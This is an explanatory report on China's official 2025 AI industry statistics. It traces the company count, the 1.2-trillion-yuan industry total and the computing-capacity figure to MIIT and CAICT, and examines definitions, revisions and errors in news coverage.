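# China's official AI industry figures for 2025: 6,000 companies, 1.2 trillion yuan and 1,590 EFLOPS

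## What the ministry announced in January 2026

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said the country had more than 6,000 artificial intelligence (AI) companies in 2025. It expected the "core" AI industry, meaning businesses that produce AI goods and services rather than those that only use them, to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan (about 172 billion US dollars) for the year. It put the country's combined computing capacity for AI work at 1,590 EFLOPS, a unit of computing speed.

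The ministry announced the figures on 21 January at a press conference about the past year's results in industry and information technology, held at the State Council Information Office, the press office of China's cabinet. Vice Minister Zhang Yunming led it, joined by two officials who also serve as ministry spokespeople: Tao Qing, head of the bureau that monitors industrial operations, and Xie Cun, head of the department for information and communications development. Zhang's opening statement, which the metals-trade service SMM translated in *State Council Information Office Holds Press Conference* (2026), had no figures for the AI industry. Those came later, when a reporter asked which industries the "AI + manufacturing" policy would favour, and how the government would deal with the unemployment or foreign restrictions that innovation might bring.

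### The wording

Zhang arranged his answer under four heads and put all three figures under the first, the industry's "foundation", alongside new domestic AI chips, industry datasets and open-source models. The Chinese transcript in China Electronics News' *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026) has the key phrases, in this order:

| Figure | Chinese wording | Literal sense | Source Zhang gave |
|---|---|---|---|
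| AI computing capacity | 达1590EFLOPS | "reached 1,590 EFLOPS" | None |
| AI companies | 超过6000家 | "exceeded 6,000" | "Relevant institutions" |
| Core AI industry | 预计突破1.2万亿元 | "expected to break 1.2 trillion yuan" | "Relevant institutions" |

Zhang attributed the last two figures to "estimates by relevant institutions" (据有关机构测算). A little later, he used a firmer expression, "preliminary accounting" (初步核算), when he gave the revenue of China's whole digital industry as about 38.3 trillion yuan. China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper, uses the same expression for the national GDP figure. Zhang thus presented the AI figures as estimates by unnamed institutions and the digital industry's revenue as the result of accounting, though the choice of one word in a spoken answer may not mean much.

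The announcement used "expected" for a year that had ended three weeks earlier, probably because few companies have final annual accounts by 21 January, so any total for the year must still rest partly on projection. The Chinese text says "in 2025", but SMM's English translation says that "by 2025" the number of AI companies "will exceed 6,000", which turns an estimate of the recent past into a forecast.

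Xie Cun also gave the computing figure, as "over" 1,590 EFLOPS, when answering a separate question about information infrastructure. He added that China had built 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips each and that its capacity ranked among the world's highest. His statement does not independently confirm the figure, because the official who gave it earlier that morning was from the same ministry.

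News coverage began to omit the qualifications within a day. *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, kept "expected" but credited the company count and the industry total to the ministry without mentioning other institutions. Caixin's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026) still described the total as "estimated" but changed the industry's "scale" to its "value", which English readers could easily take to mean stock-market value or value added, although Zhang had mentioned neither.

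The rest of his answer on AI covered AI-equipped glasses and phones, uses in steel and power, a 60-billion-yuan national investment fund, and the next steps for the "AI + manufacturing" policy, which CSET has published in English as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. He said that restructuring employment does not mean jobs will disappear and that earlier technological revolutions eventually created new work, comments The Standard also reported in *AI to drive employment restructure but not disappearance*. He did not estimate how many jobs AI might remove or add.

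### The ministry and its research institute

MIIT dates from 2008. According to China's State Council (2014), its duties include setting industrial plans, policies and standards, monitoring the daily operation of industry, and promoting innovation in communications. The ministry therefore plans for the AI industry, promotes it, and announces its size, so a large total reflects well on the ministry. Industry ministries elsewhere often combine these roles, and the combination is not evidence that anyone has inflated a number.

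Zhang did not name the "relevant institutions", but at least one is clearly the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), published the same month, gives both numbers on its first page: over 6,000 companies, and a core industry "expected" to pass 1.2 trillion yuan. It identifies the industry total as CAICT's own estimate. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026), from August, also attributes the total to CAICT.

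CAICT is older than MIIT, the ministry it belongs to. Its profile on the website of GSA, an association of mobile-equipment suppliers, dates its founding to 1957 and calls it "a specialized think-tank for the government". According to DigiChina's *China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)* (2018), a profile from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, CAICT helps set standards, run 5G trials, certify equipment and review the security of network products. CAICT also publishes white papers and contributes to legislation, and DigiChina reports that its senior leaders write articles that give MIIT's view of technology trends.

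CAICT has expertise and probably better access to Chinese companies than most outside analysts. But the phrase "relevant institutions" suggests an outside check, and CAICT is part of MIIT's own system. When the two give the same total, it should be read as a single estimate.

### Revenue and value added

Zhang called the 1.2 trillion yuan the core industry's "scale" (规模). In Chinese statistical writing, "industry scale" usually means total revenue, but Zhang did not define the term. In the same session he used more exact terms for other figures, giving the growth of industry as a whole in "value added" and the size of the digital industry in "revenue". Value added and revenue can differ a good deal.

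If a chip company sells chips to a server maker for 60 million yuan, and the server maker builds them into AI servers that it sells to a data-centre operator for 100 million, the two companies' combined revenue is 160 million yuan, although the operator paid only 100 million. The price of the chips is counted twice, once as the chip company's sales and once as part of the price of the servers.

Value added avoids this double counting. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines it as gross output (roughly sales, for most industries) minus intermediate inputs, the goods and services a producer buys and uses up. In the example, the server maker's value added is 100 million yuan minus 60 million, or 40 million. Assuming the chip company bought no inputs, its value added is the full 60 million. The two add up to 100 million, the amount the operator paid. Value added across all industries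 sums to a country's gross domestic product (GDP).

Summed revenue, by contrast, depends on how many separate companies the work passes through. If the server maker bought and absorbed the chip company, total revenue would fall from 160 million to 100 million yuan, even though the same factories still made the same chips and servers. Official Chinese statistics on industrial output work the same way. Under the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Explanatory Notes on Main Statistical Indicators*, intermediate products that a company sells count in full towards gross output, but for those that move between its own workshops, only the change in the balance over the period counts. The Shaanxi Bureau of Statistics' provincial notes of the same title state that "double counting between enterprises" is possible. Both sets of notes cover industrial output in general, not AI, but any total of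 company sales will behave the same way unless somebody removes the overlap.

Imports widen the gap further. If the server maker had bought its chips from an American supplier, its revenue would still be 100 million yuan, but only 40 million yuan of that would be value added in China.

Dividing the AI total by GDP is misleading because GDP is a sum of value added, while the 1.2 trillion yuan is very probably a sum of revenue. The result is about 0.86 percent of China's 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan. If value added were a third of that revenue, an assumption made only for illustration, the share would be about 0.29 percent. Comparing the AI total with the digital industry's 38.3 trillion yuan is less misleading because that figure is revenue. The AI total is about 3 percent of it, provided that "scale" means revenue and the digital total includes everything in the AI total.

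### Flows and stocks

The 1.2 trillion yuan is revenue accumulated over the calendar year 2025, which economists call a flow. The 6,000 companies and the 1,590 EFLOPS are stocks, meaning amounts that exist at a given moment.

The company count and computing capacity are totals at a point in time, so their dates matter, especially when the totals are growing fast. According to MIIT data cited in China Electronics News' *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), China had more than 5,300 AI companies in September 2025, and CAICT's count had passed 6,600 by June 2026. Zhang gave only the year for his count, but CAICT's report dates it to the end of 2025. He gave no date for the computing capacity, though the end of 2025 is the natural reading in a review of the year's results.

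A rise in the number of companies is also a net figure. If the count goes up by several hundred, the number of new companies could be much larger, because some firms will have closed or left the field.

Dividing 1.2 trillion yuan by 6,000 companies gives an average of 200 million yuan each, or roughly 29 million dollars. This average calls for some caution, because a company founded in December 2025 counts in full but may have contributed almost nothing to the year's revenue. Both figures are also only lower bounds ("exceeded", "expected to break"), so the true average could be above or below 200 million yuan.

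### What an EFLOPS is

FLOPS stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. The E stands for "exa", a quintillion (10^18), so China's stated capacity of 1,590 EFLOPS is 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second.

Intelligent computing capacity, as Chinese officials call it, is the combined theoretical peak speed of the equipment installed for AI work. It is comparable to the installed capacity of a country's power stations, which is the most they could generate together. The amount of computing actually done depends on how many machines are switched on, how well the software uses them and how much time they spend waiting for data. If all the machines ran at full speed for a year, they would perform about 5 × 10^28 operations.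 Neither Zhang nor Xie gave a figure for the computing actually done, which would correspond to the electricity generated.

The peak also depends on precision, because the same chip has a higher rated speed when it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Neither Zhang nor Xie specified the precision in January 2026. In April, Zhang specified it for an updated figure, which China Electronics News' *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026) printed with the label "FP16" for 16-bit numbers.

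### Questions to ask of each figure

How reliable each figure is depends on who estimated it and from what data. CAICT estimated the industry total, but it is unclear what data it used. Zhang and Xie did not say who estimated the computing capacity. Reliability also depends on what the estimate counts, such as whether a company that merely adds a chatbot to its product is an AI company, or whether a phone maker's sales count toward the core industry in full, in part or not at all. The date matters too, especially for the number of companies and the computing capacity, which are measured at a point in time rather than over a year.

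The hardest question is whether independent evidence supports the three figures. The ministry's statements, CAICT's report and the news stories about them all trace back to one source, so they don't confirm one another. An independent test would need other evidence, such as company accounts, the totals that local governments publish, or the number of AI chips that China has bought and made.

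## Tracing each figure to its source and its later versions

Of the three January figures, the company count and industry total can be traced to CAICT, but the computing capacity can be traced only to the ministry.

### From the press conference back to CAICT

CAICT's January 2026 report includes the count and total that Zhang used, along with an estimate of more than 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24 percent.

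The 1.2 trillion yuan total predates that report. On 15 December 2025, *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元* (2025), in the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, reported that CAICT expected the core industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan for the year, on a "preliminary estimate" (初步测算). At about the same time, *2025年人工智能核心产业规模有望破万亿元* (2025), from the state broadcaster CCTV, quoted Wei Kai, head of CAICT's AI research institute, as saying that the 2025 figure would pass 1.2 trillion and that growth would speed up. According to Xinhua's *Research institute* (2025), CAICT made its remarks at an industry forum in Beijing.

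CAICT therefore had its number at least two weeks before the year ended, and Zhang repeated it five weeks later, still describing it as "expected". The published threshold did not change, whether or not CAICT recalculated in between. CAICT and Zhang both gave a company count in January, but none of the three December reports includes one.

The 1,590 EFLOPS figure cannot be traced as far. Zhang named no source for it, and the computing cluster section of CAICT's report has no national total. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another research institute under MIIT, wrote in China Electronics News on 13 January that the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur had estimated China's 2025 capacity at 1,037.3 EFLOPS. That is about a third below the ministry's figure, so the ministry evidently did not use their estimate.

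### The figures from December 2025 to December 2026

Officials went on repeating the figures through 2026, sometimes with a new number and sometimes without a date.

| Date of statement | Who made it | Core industry total (yuan) | AI companies | Computing (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | CAICT | Expected to exceed 1.2 trillion in 2025 | – | – |
| 26 December 2025 | MIIT's annual work conference | Over 1 trillion in 2025 | – | – |
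| January 2026 | CAICT's report | Expected to exceed 1.2 trillion in 2025 | Over 6,000 at end of 2025 | – |
| 21 January | Vice Minister Zhang Yunming | Expected to exceed 1.2 trillion in 2025 | Over 6,000 in 2025 | 1,590 |
| 5 March | Minister Li Lecheng | Over 1.2 trillion in 2025 | Over 6,200 "last year" | – |
| 17 July | Vice Minister Ke Jixin | Over 1.2 trillion, no year | Over 6,200, no date | 2,185, no date |
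| 20 July | Xie Cun of MIIT | – | – | 2,185 at end of June 2026 |
| 3 August | CAICT | Over 1.2 trillion in 2025, up 40% | Over 6,600 as of June 2026 | – |
| 2 December | Wei Wei of MIIT | Over 1.2 trillion, no year | Over 6,600, no date | – |

Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025) reports the work conference's figure as "over 1 trillion" yuan. This is more likely the earlier 1.2 trillion estimate rounded down than a cut of 200 billion yuan in under two weeks. The People's Daily and CCTV had both put "over a trillion" in their headlines and 1.2 trillion in the text below.

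In March, Li reported the forecast number as an actual result, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). His count of 6,200 companies is also for 2025, so the increase from January's 6,000 does not come from companies founded in the first weeks of 2026. The March count could be more complete, or just less rounded.

The fullest account of Ke's July speech is TMTPost's *工信部副部长柯吉欣* (2026), a short item credited to the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) confirms that he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, but includes none of the figures. Xie Cun, who had also given the January number, is a better source for the computing capacity. According to Yicai's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026), he told a State Council press conference three days after Ke's speech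 that capacity had reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June.

CAICT's August statement is the most useful of the later ones because it includes the year the total covers, the month of the company count and a growth rate. The technology site ITHome dates the statement to 3 August in *中国信通院：2025 年我国人工智能产业规模超 1.2 万亿元，同比增长 40%* (2026). This time CAICT wrote "AI industry" without "core", so it is unclear whether it was still measuring the same thing.

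The arithmetic suggests that it was. TechNode (2025) had reported CAICT's 2024 total in three parts, of 309.9, 31.5 and 566.5 billion yuan. They add up to 907.9 billion, and 40 percent growth on that base gives:

907.9 billion × 1.40 ≈ 1,271 billion yuan

The growth rates CAICT gave in August for the three parts produce almost the same total, so "over 1.2 trillion" probably means about 1.27 trillion yuan. The December forecast required growth of only about 32 percent, so CAICT may have raised its estimate for 2025 by some 70 billion yuan without changing the headline number.

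### Why the December 2026 total does not show a standstill

Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported on 2 December that the industry "has surpassed" that amount and credited the figure to Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department. The January announcement also used the 1.2 trillion figure, so readers comparing the two may conclude that the industry stopped growing between January and December.

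Neither Xinhua nor the CCTV report behind its story states which year the total describes. *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (Wang, Sun and Du, 2026), the CCTV report, says only "at present" (目前). The reporters give the total and the company count in their own words, and quote Wei only on AI use in factories, humanoid robots, and shipments of AI phones and computers.

Both numbers are most likely CAICT's from August, in which case the total is for 2025 and the count is for June 2026. In July, TMTPost's account likewise gave no year for Ke's total, but a China Information News article on the same conference gave the year for the 1.2 trillion yuan as 2025. Nobody could have had a full-year total for 2026 on 2 December. At most there could have been a forecast, and a year earlier CAICT's forecast did not appear until mid-December.

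Even if Wei meant 2026, "over 1.2 trillion" is a lower bound, so it would also be true of an industry worth 1.6 trillion yuan.

The other evidence for 2026 points to growth, though none of it measures the core industry directly. *从世界人工智能大会看国产AI集群化突破* (2026), published on Xinhua's website in July, said "AI-related" industry was expected to grow by more than 30 percent for the year, but did not name the forecaster. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reported that industrial output in AI-related sectors rose by more than 30 percent in the first half. Those sectors include all integrated-circuit manufacturing, and many chips have nothing to do with AI. Still, either number would be hard to reconcile with a flat year for the core industry.

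### Two totals for 2024

A growth rate for 2025 is only as reliable as the 2024 total used to calculate it, and published totals for 2024 range from nearly 600 billion yuan to more than 900 billion.

The lowest figure is in Xinmin Weekly's *人工智能产业，大爆发* (2025), a March magazine article that gives no source for it. The magazine may have reused an old number, because the figure is very close to the 578.4 billion that China Daily (2024) reported for 2023.

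The 700 billion yuan figure seems to have started with CCID. According to Global Times' *What does China's $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025), a CCID report of 26 April 2025 put the industry above 700 billion yuan in 2024, after several years of growth above 20 percent. The China Internet Network Information Center repeated the total and the growth rate that summer, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025).

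Beijing's city government apparently used the same total. In *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (June 2025), it put the capital's core AI industries at nearly 350 billion yuan and its AI companies at more than 2,400, and described each as half of the national figure. Doubling them gives about 700 billion yuan and 4,800 companies.

Three months later, on 24 September, Yicai Global (2025) reported a much higher total from CAICT: more than 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24 percent. CAICT did not explain the difference when it repeated the figure in its January report, and TechNode did not explain it in its account of the new data.

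"Revision" is a slightly misleading word for this, because officials and the press switched between totals from two separate institutes, CCID and CAICT. CAICT was not correcting a 700 billion figure of its own.

The growth rates suggest that the gap is between two series that rise at a similar pace from different levels. If 907.9 billion yuan was 24 percent more than the year before, CAICT's total for 2023 must have been about 732 billion, compared with the 578.4 billion published at the time. CAICT's level is therefore about 27 percent higher for 2023 and 30 percent higher for 2024. Growth from 578.4 billion to 700 billion is 21 percent, which fits CCID's "above 20 percent". A wider definition or fuller coverage of companies would produce this pattern, but a late discovery of extra sales in 2024 alone would not. It is still unknown which businesses account for the extra 200 billion yuan.

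Mixing the two series gives badly wrong results. Growth from CCID's 700 billion yuan to CAICT's 1.2 trillion would be 71 percent, but CAICT reports 40 percent on its own base. Beijing's "half" has the same problem because 350 billion yuan is only 39 percent of 907.9 billion, though the city's total might also rise under CAICT's method.

### Errors in retelling

The CCID article of 13 January 2026 put the core industry above 900 billion yuan "as of September 2025" and credited the figure to MIIT, but that date belonged to the company count printed next to it. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) had dated the figures separately, giving 5,300 companies as of September and 900 billion yuan for 2024. The mistake is hard to catch because it seems to confirm the forecast, since 900 billion yuan in nine months is equivalent to 1.2 trillion in twelve.

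A month later, China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) said the core industry would pass 1.2 trillion yuan "in 2026", with growth of nearly 30 percent. CAICT and Zhang had both given the year as 2025. The growth rate is also odd, because a rise from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan is 33 percent.

The dates on reposted stories can also mislead. Henan province's government website carries the Xinhua story about MIIT's work conference under the date 10 February 2026. A reader who trusts that date will think the ministry announced 1.2 trillion in January and then lowered the figure to "over 1 trillion" in February. The text still places the conference on "Friday", but 10 February was a Tuesday.

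The same China Daily article wrongly credits the count of 6,000 companies to the National Bureau of Statistics. The bureau's newspaper prints the ministry's AI figures, as it did in July, and a similar reprint may have caused the confusion. The error matters because readers will reasonably trust a national statistics office more than a ministry's own institute.

CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026) called the total "output value" and wrote that it "reached" 1.2 trillion yuan, while Li had said "more than" 1.2 trillion. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) called it "market size". Output value is the worth of what companies produce, whether or not they sell it that year. Market size usually means what customers in a country spend, so it includes imports and leaves out exports. TechNode and Xinhua both described the three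 parts of CAICT's 2024 total as revenue, which is the best available evidence that the industry's "scale" also means revenue.

New Express, in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS 同比增长177％* (2026), explained 2,185 EFLOPS as 2,185 times ten billion (百亿) operations per second. The correct multiplier is a quintillion (百亿亿). The newspaper dropped one character, 亿, and so understated the country's computing capacity by a factor of 100 million.

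News outlets converted the 1.2 trillion yuan to between $166 billion and $180 billion. The last column below shows the exchange rate each conversion implies.

| Date | Outlet | Billion US dollars | Yuan per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Xinhua | 170 | 7.06 |
| 22 January 2026 | Xinhua | 171.39 | 7.00 |
| 13 February | China Daily | 166 | 7.23 |
| 5 March | Xinhua | 173.9 | 6.90 |
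| 6 March | CGTN | 165.78 | 7.24 |
| 7 August | China Daily | 177 | 6.78 |
| 2 December | Xinhua | 178.9 | 6.71 |
| 3 December | Global Times | 180.1 | 6.66 |

Global Times' dollar figure is almost 9 percent higher than CGTN's, though the yuan total is the same. Most of the increase comes from a stronger yuan, as Xinhua's own series shows. CGTN and China Daily's February article seem to have used an out-of-date exchange rate. On the same day that CGTN converted Li's total to 165.78 billion dollars, Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) gave 174 billion, in line with Xinhua.

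Revenue earned over all of 2025, however, should be converted at that year's average exchange rate, not the rate on the day of a speech. News conversions from 2025 imply about 7.29 yuan to the dollar in April and 7.04 in late December. An average in that range would put the total at roughly 165 to 170 billion dollars. The two outlets that used an outdated rate came closer to this total than those that used the December 2026 rate.

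### How to cite the figures

1. Find the period that the number describes. The date of the speech or web page is not enough, and if the source gives no period, write that it gives none.
2. Credit the industry total to CAICT and the computing capacity to MIIT. For the company count, cite CAICT's dated versions: over 6,000 at the end of 2025 and over 6,600 in June 2026.
3. Keep "more than", and keep "expected" when quoting the January 2026 announcement.
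4. Take both years of any growth rate from the same institute.
5. Give the total in yuan. If readers need dollars, state the exchange rate.

For the industry total, a citation that meets these conditions could read: "CAICT estimated in August 2026 that the scale (probably revenue) of China's core AI industry was more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent from 2024."

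## How AI companies are counted

CAICT gives a date for each of its company counts, but its announcements do not include the rule for deciding what an AI company is. Depending on the rule, the same corporate group can add from zero to seven companies to the total.

### The choices behind any count

The number of AI companies depends partly on whether the count uses legal entities or corporate groups. A legal entity is a company with its own registration, and a large group may own dozens of them. Counting legal entities suits a city government because each subsidiary has a local address. Counting groups makes more sense for estimating how many independent competitors there are.

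Anyone counting AI companies also has to decide how much of a company's business must be AI. Some companies sell only AI products, while many sell one alongside a long list of other products. A company can stay registered for years after it stops operating, so a count may include companies that no longer do business. A count may cover only developers of AI models, or it may also include chip makers, robot makers and integrators, which install and connect other companies' systems for customers.

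Take an invented group with seven legal entities. "Business scope" is the list of activities that a Chinese company files when it registers.

| Legal entity | Revenue (billion yuan) | Revenue from AI (billion yuan) | "AI" in its business scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Model developer | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| AI chip maker | 2 | 2 | No |
| Robot maker | 3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Integrator | 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
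| Appliance maker | 20 | 1 | No |
| Dormant subsidiary | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The group adds a different number to the national count under almost every rule:

| Rule | Companies counted |
|---|---|
| Every legal entity in a group that sells AI | 7 |
| Legal entities with "AI" in their business scope | 5 |
| Legal entities with any AI revenue | 5 |
| Legal entities that earn most of their revenue from AI | 3 |
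| Legal entities that develop AI models | 1 |
| Groups with any AI revenue | 1 |
| Groups that earn most of their revenue from AI | 0 |

The count of zero is due to the appliance maker, which is so large that AI brings in only 22 percent of the group's revenue (6 billion of 27 billion yuan). Two of the rules each count five companies, but not the same five. A search of business scopes includes the holding company and the dormant subsidiary, which sell nothing, and misses the chip maker and the appliance maker, which sell AI products.

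Reorganisation can also change the count. If the model developer moved its medical team into a new subsidiary, most counts of legal entities would rise by one, even though the group's staff and products stayed the same.

### What is known of CAICT's method

CAICT's January report gives the count in one sentence, which describes the companies only as forming a complete industrial system that covers underlying infrastructure, models, frameworks and industry applications. CAICT used nearly the same words in its August statement. The count therefore seems to include suppliers such as chip makers as well as model developers.

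The boundary of the application layer is the hardest to draw. The government's guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南* (2024), describes this layer as the use of AI technology in industry settings. Read broadly, that could include any software company with a factory as a customer. According to TechNode, CAICT said that AI phones, computers and connected vehicles had driven the layer's revenue in 2024. CAICT has not said whether it uses the same boundary for companies as for revenue. If it does, the count includes some phone and car makers.

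The published accounts of the counts also leave out:

- whether the unit is a legal entity or a group
- the minimum share of revenue, if any, that must come from AI
- the data CAICT searches, and how it removes companies that have closed
- the list of companies itself, without which outsiders cannot check whether a given company is on it

In November 2026 Yao Jia, deputy head of MIIT's science and technology department, said China had more than 6,600 "core companies" (核心企业), according to China.com.cn's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026). Yao was most likely describing the same list as CAICT's August count of "AI companies", because the number is the same, although "core" might suggest a stricter test that leaves out businesses that only use AI.

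Researchers have complained for years about the missing definition. *人工智能统计与核算问题研究* (Peng, Peng and Chen, 2022) said that neither China nor other countries had a unified standard for AI accounting, and that official statistics had fallen behind the industry. It proposed a classification with levels for AI foundations, AI products and AI applications. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) still described an "urgent need" to clarify what the statistics should cover.

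### The two standards CAICT is drafting

CAICT has led work on two industry standards that could fill this gap. Both appeared in MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), a draft plan released for comment in March 2025.

| Chinese title | Literal sense | Project number |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能产业边界界定参考 | Reference for defining the boundary of the AI industry | YDCPZT0463-2025 |
| 人工智能企业认定方法 | Method for identifying AI companies | YDCPZT0464-2025 |

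These are project numbers, which differ from the number a standard receives when it is issued. The plan makes both standards voluntary and allows 12 months for each. It contains no criteria for deciding whether a company qualifies, such as revenue, products or patents.

CAICT is drafting the standard with the Beijing Information Technology Development Center, the Jiangsu AI society and the Shenzhen AI industry association. No AI company is involved, though Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business are drafting many of the other standards in the plan. Their absence keeps companies from setting the criteria for their own inclusion. But the regional bodies have an interest in a broad definition, because it gives their regions more AI companies to report.

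An MIIT committee on AI standards is responsible for both projects, and the ministry's plan for setting up the committee places its secretariat at CAICT. CAICT, which counts the companies, is also writing the rule for counting them.

By July 2025 the authorities had formally approved the relevant projects and drawn up preliminary indicators for measuring the industry, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). In August 2026 China Daily reported that CAICT had led the drafting to give statisticians, policymakers and businesses a common standard. The report gave no tests, final standard numbers or date of issue, so it is unclear whether the standards are in force.

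The January count probably did not use the standards in final form. The standards projects were approved between March and July 2025, so a 12-month schedule would have ended between March and July 2026, after Zhang's announcement. CAICT may have applied a draft of the tests, but neither its January report nor the August news story connects the standards with the count.

Two industry associations have their own standards for rating AI companies, with names similar to the two CAICT is drafting but separate from them. The Internet Society of China issued T/ISC 0116-2026, on assessing AI companies' "comprehensive strength", as Huanqiu's *《人工智能企业综合实力评估规范 通用框架》发布* (2026) reported in September. Suzhou's AI industry association circulated a draft guide for grading AI companies, *人工智能企业等级评价指南* (2025).

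### From 5,100 to 6,600 in eleven months

The count rose by about 1,500 companies, or 29 percent, between July 2025 and June 2026. The increase was uneven:

| Period | Rise in the published count | Months | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| September to December 2025 | 700 | 3 | 233 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 600 | 6 | 100 |

In the last quarter of 2025 the count grew more than twice as fast as before or after. Rounding explains little of this, because even if "over 5,300" meant 5,399 in September, the count rose by at least 601 by the end of December, or 200 a month. Minister Li's later figure of over 6,200 for 2025 widens the gap to 300 a month in the last quarter, compared with about 67 a month in the following half-year.

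The jump could have come from a burst of new businesses, a year-end update of CAICT's database, or a change in its rule for counting companies. If CAICT had begun applying a draft of its new company test that autumn, that might have caused such a jump, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Very young companies are also hard to detect. A company founded in November will rarely have a product, a patent or much revenue by December, so a count that requires any of these will miss it until later. Many of the companies added in December may therefore have been founded in 2024 or earlier, unless CAICT counts companies as soon as they register.

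CAICT put China's share of the world's AI companies at 15 percent in both September 2025 and June 2026, so its world count must also have grown by roughly a quarter. This could be because its database expanded or because the number of AI companies rose sharply worldwide.

The net change in any company count has several parts:

change = (new companies − closures) + (existing companies that enter AI − companies that leave it) + (corrections and changes of rule)

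The number of companies can rise by the same amount for different reasons. It would rise by 1,500 if 2,000 companies were founded, 800 closed and 300 older companies launched AI products. It would also rise by 1,500 if 500 companies were founded, 200 closed and CAICT added 1,200 that it had previously overlooked. The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these cases.

CAICT could separate the parts of the change in its company count by comparing its lists for July 2025 and June 2026. It could match companies by their unified social credit code, an 18-character identifier that every registered Chinese company keeps even if it changes its name. A company that is only on the later list and registered after July 2025 is new. If it registered earlier, the date of its first AI product or sale would show whether it had entered AI recently or CAICT had missed it before. Closure records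 would show which of the companies that dropped off the list had shut down. CAICT would also need to recount July 2025 under the June 2026 rule to avoid counting a change of definition as growth.

### Larger and smaller counts

Searches of China's business registry for "AI-related" companies give far larger numbers than CAICT's. Commercial databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha typically look for keywords in a company's name or business scope. The business scope covers what a company may want to do as well as what it does, and a company can list AI software there without having any AI product, staff or sales. Such searches are useful for tracking how many founders want their companies labelled as AI, but they greatly overcount working AI businesses, even though they miss some real ones, like the chip maker in the invented group.

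Narrower rules produce much smaller numbers. China Daily's July 2025 article included several alongside the count of 5,100 companies:

| What is counted | Number | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies in China | Over 6,600 | June 2026 | CAICT's, unpublished |
| Large models released in China | 1,509 | July 2025 | Models, from any number of developers |
| Listed AI companies in China | Over 300 | July 2025 | Shares trade on a stock exchange; AI test unpublished |
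| Large models filed in Shanghai | 137 | 2025 | Models that have completed the official filing |
| AI "unicorns" in China | 71 | July 2025 | Usually, private start-ups worth at least 1 billion US dollars |

Unicorns are a small subset of funded start-ups, companies that have raised money from outside investors. A database of funded start-ups leaves out businesses that funded their growth from sales, and usually also the subsidiaries of large groups. It depends on investors or founders disclosing their deals, so it tends to miss small and early investments.

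The Shanghai figure, from the city's science and technology commission (上海市科委), is a total of filings. The law generally requires companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to file with the internet regulator. One developer can file several models, while a company that makes chips, or sells AI only to factories, may never file any. The total is therefore good evidence of how many models have official clearance, but a poor measure of how many AI companies there are.

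### What the count can be used for

If the counting rule stays the same, a rising count is reasonable evidence that more businesses find it worthwhile to offer products or services that include AI. A breakdown by province or city would also show how widely these businesses are spread, provided that subsidiaries of groups based elsewhere, such as a Beijing group's subsidiary in Chengdu, are counted the same way everywhere.

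CAICT's best-known regional figure measures the industry's scale rather than the number of companies. Its August statement said that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together had more than 80 percent of the industry's scale. China Daily's English version said "more than 80 percent of the national total" a few lines below the company count, so a reader could easily take it to mean companies. The five places could have a much smaller share of the companies if their companies are larger than average.

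The number of AI companies is a poor guide to technical capability. According to CAICT's January report, the number of companies actively developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, had fallen markedly. The total number of AI companies was rising at the time, which can happen when new companies build on other developers' models rather than developing their own.

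The count also doesn't measure how revenue is distributed. According to the July 2025 China Daily article, the roughly 300 listed companies earned about 70 percent of the industry's revenue. They made up about 6 percent of the 5,100 companies, and the other 4,800 earned the remaining 30 percent. The average listed company therefore earned about 37 times as much as the average unlisted one. If 1,000 average unlisted companies had closed, the count would have fallen by about 20 percent and the industry's revenue by about 6 percent.

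## What the 1.2 trillion yuan contains

More than half of the 1.2 trillion yuan comes from products and services that use AI, and most of the rest comes from the chips, servers and data behind them. AI models bring in about 7 percent. CAICT has published enough growth rates to rebuild the total layer by layer, but it has not published its rules for deciding how much of the value of a phone or car to count.

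### The three layers

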